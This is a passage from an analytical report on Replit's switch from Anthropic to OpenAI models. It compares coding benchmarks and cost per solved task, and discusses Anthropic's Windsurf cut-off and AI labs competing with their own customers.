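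All of these scores are low because errors build up. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tested nine top models on 69 engineering projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps that build on code the agent has already written. The best model solved 18.5 percent of the projects, and 38 projects went unsolved by all nine. ViBench 2.0's best score of 65 percent is high by comparison, but each step in Lin's test is several hours of work for an engineer.

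### Why the leader changes from test to test

Each kind of work requires different strengths. To build a new app, a model has to work out everything the user will expect and connect the parts, but it can organize the code in any way. To change existing code, it has to read carefully and follow other people's conventions. On a long project, it has to work with the results of its own earlier decisions.

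The scoring rule alone can also change which model wins. If one model passed 31 of 32 plans in every build, and another passed all 32 in half its builds and 28 in the rest, the first would average 97 percent and the second 94. But only the second would ever deliver a fully working product, which it would do half the time. The first model would win on the original ViBench and the second on version 2.0.

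Harnesses and effort levels also differ. Specific Labs ran Fable in Anthropic's Claude Code and Astra in OpenAI's Codex, so its scores apply to those combinations and might not hold in Replit's harness.

### Was performance a good reason to switch?

Masad's claim is plausible for Replit's own test, the one it cares about most, but weak as a general statement about which lab's models build better apps. The two outside tests of building from scratch disagree, and the more recent one favors Anthropic. OpenAI had probably caught up with Anthropic by October, but there is no good public evidence that it had a clear lead.

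OpenAI may have needed only to catch up, because when two models are about equally good, the cheaper one is the better choice. In *Agents on Rails*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $0.52 a run and solved 84 percent of its runs, or $0.62 per solved task. Kryukov and Petrov reported in September that Fable 5.1 solved 58 of its 63 runs (92 percent) for $75 in total, which is $1.29 per solved task. Fable was more reliable, but Sol cost about half as much per solved task. Before Masad spoke, GPT-6 Sol lowered the price per token by a further half or more.

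Luna was far cheaper still. Its 63 runs cost 91 cents in total, and it solved the task in 73 percent of them, at about two cents per solved task. That supports using Luna in Free Mode but not for whole products, since it scored 28 percent in Mercor's test.

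## When a model supplier is also a competitor

Neither Masad nor Replit appears to have said publicly what was wrong with the Anthropic partnership. Masad gave that partnership as a reason on stage, and in his follow-up he cited the strength of the partnership with OpenAI, which may just have been praise for OpenAI. The only specific grievance on record is the dispute Parekh describes over Anthropic's discount.

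Anthropic sells tools that do some of what Replit does, which is another possible source of friction. Other Anthropic customers complained about such competition in 2026, and in 2025 one coding company lost most of its access to Claude. No public evidence ties these disputes to Masad's decision.

### The Windsurf cut-off

Windsurf makes an AI coding tool and, like Replit, offers models from several labs. In spring 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. At the start of June, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.x models that Windsurf bought from it directly. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company got "less than five days of notice", according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*.

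Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity through other providers, but not enough to meet demand. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that free users and Pro trial users could use Claude only with their own API key, which meant opening an Anthropic account and paying Anthropic directly. Windsurf also temporarily cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to try an alternative.

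American Bazaar reports that Mohan said Windsurf had wanted to "pay them for the full capacity". Windsurf also warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm many others in the industry.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, gave two reasons for cutting off Windsurf a few days later. The main one was the reported purchase. He thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell its models to OpenAI, according to The Decoder. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to save it for lasting customers. But Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) points out that OpenAI had not confirmed the purchase. As far as outsiders knew, Anthropic had cut off a company that was still independent.

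OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July 2025. Google hired Mohan and some of his researchers, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company within days. Cognition announced that Windsurf had regained full access to the latest Claude models, about six weeks after losing it.

That outcome suggests that ownership mattered more than capacity, since Anthropic probably did not solve its shortage in six weeks. It also suggests that Anthropic objected to OpenAI in particular, because Cognition got access even though its product, Devin, competes with Anthropic's own coding agent. If so, Replit was in little danger of the same treatment unless a rival lab tried to buy it.

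A similar cut-off would have hurt Replit badly in June 2025, when Replit Agent ran mainly on one Claude model. Replit bought much of its Claude access through Google, which might have helped, but Windsurf's indirect supply had run out quickly. By October 2026 Replit could switch labs in days, so a cut-off would have done much less harm.

The move to OpenAI may have added a smaller risk that Anthropic would give Replit lower priority if Claude capacity ran short again. Kaplan said Anthropic wanted to serve customers who would keep working with it "sustainably", and Replit doesn't look like one now that it has moved most of its spending elsewhere.

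### Anthropic's own building tools

Anthropic's products have overlapped with Replit's for as long as Replit Agent has existed. Anthropic released both of the models behind Replit's early agents alongside its own products for making software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 with Artifacts, which lets people make small web apps and documents inside a conversation with Claude. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a preview of Claude Code, a coding agent for programmers.

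In April 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Design, which makes designs and prototypes from a description. Replit had offered its own Design Mode since November 2025 and launched a fuller tool, Replit Design, in summer 2026.

Anthropic's products overlap only partly with Replit's. Claude Code could write the whole site for Velocity, the car-rental business, but the owner would probably have to arrange the hosting and database herself, which Replit's customers pay to avoid. Claude Design is closer to Replit's market because it requires no knowledge of code.

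Masad didn't sound worried about any of this in his summer interview with Platformer. He boasted that Replit had invented the coding agent and that "Claude Code and all these others copied us". When asked about design, he said that Moonshot's model Kimi was now better at it than Claude and that Replit offered Kimi. That was the closest he came to discussing dependence on a single lab, and he presented model choice as a selling point rather than as protection against that dependence.

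He may have been polite because the interviewer's fiancé works at Anthropic, a connection the interviewer disclosed. But in the same conversation he volunteered that Replit had "some trouble" working with Apple, so he was willing to criticize a partner in public.

### The complaints of June 2026

Other customers and partners, however, were growing fearful of Anthropic's power and its competing apps, according to an 11 June 2026 briefing listed on the page of The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*.

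The clearest case is Figma, the design software company. It withdrew from the launch of Claude Design after learning that the tool would compete with its own, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting. Anthropic had also added legal and financial features that competed with startups such as Harvey and Rogo. It used to tell customers when it was about to release a competing product but no longer always does, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders*.

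A second complaint was about the models themselves. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that Anthropic quietly reduced Fable 5's performance when customers used it to build their own AI software or hardware. After a backlash, Anthropic said it would at least notify customers when they were getting a weaker model. It isn't clear whether any work on Replit triggered the restriction. But hidden changes are awkward for a company that chooses models by testing them, since it can't tell what caused a poor score.

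On 12 June, Anthropic suspended customers' access to its latest models after a government order, three days after releasing them. Fable 5 didn't return until 2 July. Any company that had moved all its work to Fable would have had to use another model for almost three weeks, though the suspension had nothing to do with competition.

In response to complaints about competition, an Anthropic representative named Mohiuddin said that "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor" and that the company was not trying to replace markets, according to Semafor. Both companies did survive, and Replit grew enormously while Claude Code was on sale. But a company can survive while losing customers it would otherwise have won, and Shopifreaks reports that Claude Code had overtaken both Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

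Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* argues that investors probably overreacted to Anthropic's new products when they sold shares in legal and financial software companies. It expects most law and finance firms to keep using outside vendors because they won't program their own critical software. That is more reassuring for Thomson Reuters than for Replit, whose customers want to make their own software.

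### How a supplier can squeeze a customer

A lab can pressure a customer it competes with without cutting off access, because the lab runs its own apps at cost while the customer pays the API price. For example, the build of Velocity's site costs $4.90 in tokens with Claude Opus 5.5 at list price. If running the model for that build cost Anthropic $2 (an invented figure), Anthropic could sell the same build in its own app for $3 and make $1, while Replit would lose $1.90 by matching the price. A 30 percent discount would lower Replit's token bill to $3.43, but it would still lose 43 cents at that price.

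Discounts therefore matter more to Replit than to a customer that doesn't compete with its supplier. If Anthropic withdrew one, for whatever reason, Replit would have to raise its prices or accept a lower margin, while Anthropic's own tools would be unaffected. There is no evidence that Anthropic refused the discount because Replit is a competitor, and its strictness seems to have been general policy.

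Anthropic's subscriptions show a milder version of the same advantage. In spring 2026 the company stopped letting subscribers use flat-fee plans with outside agent tools. Anthropic's Boris Cherny said the plans "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). In May Anthropic allowed the tools again, but only through a separate monthly credit, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports.

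Replit didn't lose anything directly, because it pays for tokens and doesn't run on its customers' Claude subscriptions. Anthropic even said it was giving priority to API customers, among others. But a programmer with a Claude subscription could use Claude Code for a flat fee and would have to pay again to have Claude do the same work on Replit.

### OpenAI competes with Replit too

OpenAI is no safer by this test. It released Codex, its coding agent, as a command-line tool in April 2025 and as a cloud service in May. In October 2025 it added Agent Builder, for assembling AI agents on a visual canvas, a month after Replit Agent became able to build agents from a description. In July 2025, The Information described OpenAI as having a "long habit" of launching products that compete with startups built on its models. OpenAI also tried to buy Windsurf, a coding tool that competed with some of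 OpenAI's own customers, for $3 billion.

OpenAI can squeeze Replit in the same way, because it also runs Codex on its own models at cost. For now it has good reason not to. In May it was using Anthropic's restrictions to attract programmers to Codex, and in August it promised several future products with Replit, according to Forlini. A lab trying to win customers from a rival tends to offer them good terms, but it has less reason to once it has won them.

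Changing labs therefore mostly shifted Replit's risk from Anthropic to OpenAI. Replit is now more exposed in one respect, because Free Mode depends on OpenAI's Luna, and Anthropic had no equivalent at a similar price. The contract with OpenAI might offset some of this risk if it guarantees prices or capacity for a fixed period, but its terms aren't public.

Being able to switch suppliers reduces the risk, and Replit had largely built that ability before October by supporting several labs' models. Many other companies have done the same. A chart in Messer's *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026) shows the share of enterprises running three or more model families rising from 68 to 81 percent. A second supplier protects Replit from a sudden cut-off or a bad contract, but it offers less protection against the price squeeze if every leading lab also sells building tools.

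Open-weight models would help more, because Replit could run them on servers it rents and no lab could withdraw them. But none of the open-weight models tested in ViBench 2.0 delivered a fully working product, so Replit can't yet rely on them for its hardest work.

### Meta and Microsoft

Other large customers besides Replit cut back on Claude in 2026. In early October, The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported that Meta and Microsoft were pushing employees towards other tools. IT之家's *消息称Meta和微软要求员工减少使用Claude，多用自家AI节省成本* (2026) summarizes the details in Chinese.

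Microsoft executives had expected the company's own use of Anthropic's AI to cost at least $1 billion a year. They told employees to rely more on Microsoft's tools, and the company later cut the budget by more than a third. Microsoft still sells Claude to its cloud customers, much as Replit still offers Claude to users who want it.

At Meta, the number of employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 to about 30,000. Meta laid off around 10 percent of its staff that spring, which would account for only about 6,000 of the lost users if Claude Code users were laid off at the same rate. Most of the rest probably moved to Meta's own tools. One of these, MetaCode, has more than 30,000 users inside the company. Another, Muse Code, runs on Meta's own models, and Meta is testing it with outside customers.

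Even after that drop, Meta spent more than $105 million on Claude Code in 28 days, or about $3,500 per user. At that rate it would spend almost $1.4 billion a year, around 14 times the reported minimum value of Replit's contract with OpenAI.

Replit, Meta and Microsoft all wanted to save money, but Meta and Microsoft had their own tools to fall back on. Replit gave up on building its own top model in 2024, so it could save only by finding a cheaper lab. Replit also resells the tokens it buys, so it may lose money on every customer if tokens cost too much, while overuse by Meta's employees increases Meta's internal bill. Meta is building a rival to its supplier's product, which is the reverse of Replit's situation. Rippling, which moved its engineers' work to OpenAI because of price, is a closer match for Replit.

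Anthropic was vulnerable too. According to IT之家, its IPO prospectus said that two customers provided about a quarter of its revenue and that most large customers had no long-term agreement, so they could cut their spending at any time. Many people assume the two are Meta and Microsoft. If so, they must buy far more Claude for other purposes, such as Microsoft's sales to cloud customers, because Meta's recent spending on Claude Code and Microsoft's original budget for its employees' use of Claude would together be only about 5 percent of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue.

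The prospectus also suggests why Anthropic might have wanted a larger commitment from Replit before extending its discount. A company about to sell shares would want to show investors that its customers had committed to future spending. Anthropic was not short of demand overall. Kanchwala notes in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* that it still led in adoption by US businesses.

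### What Masad probably meant by the partnership

Competition from Anthropic is a weak explanation for Masad's complaint, mainly because of the timing. Artifacts, Claude Code and Claude Design were all available by late May 2026, when he was still calling work with Anthropic "super fun". He also then chose OpenAI, which competes with Replit in much the same way.

The events of June fit the timing better. Replit adopted Fable that summer, soon after Anthropic restricted the model without telling customers and then suspended it. The restriction and suspension could have made Masad less willing to depend on Anthropic, but he hasn't said so, and the suspension followed a government order.

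The dispute over the discount is still the best explanation for the switch. It is the only reported disagreement between the two companies, and OpenAI offered Replit what Anthropic had refused. The joint launch in August may also have helped OpenAI, since it showed that OpenAI was willing to build and promote products with Replit. In that case, Masad may have had no serious complaint about Anthropic beyond price, and simply found OpenAI more eager for his business.
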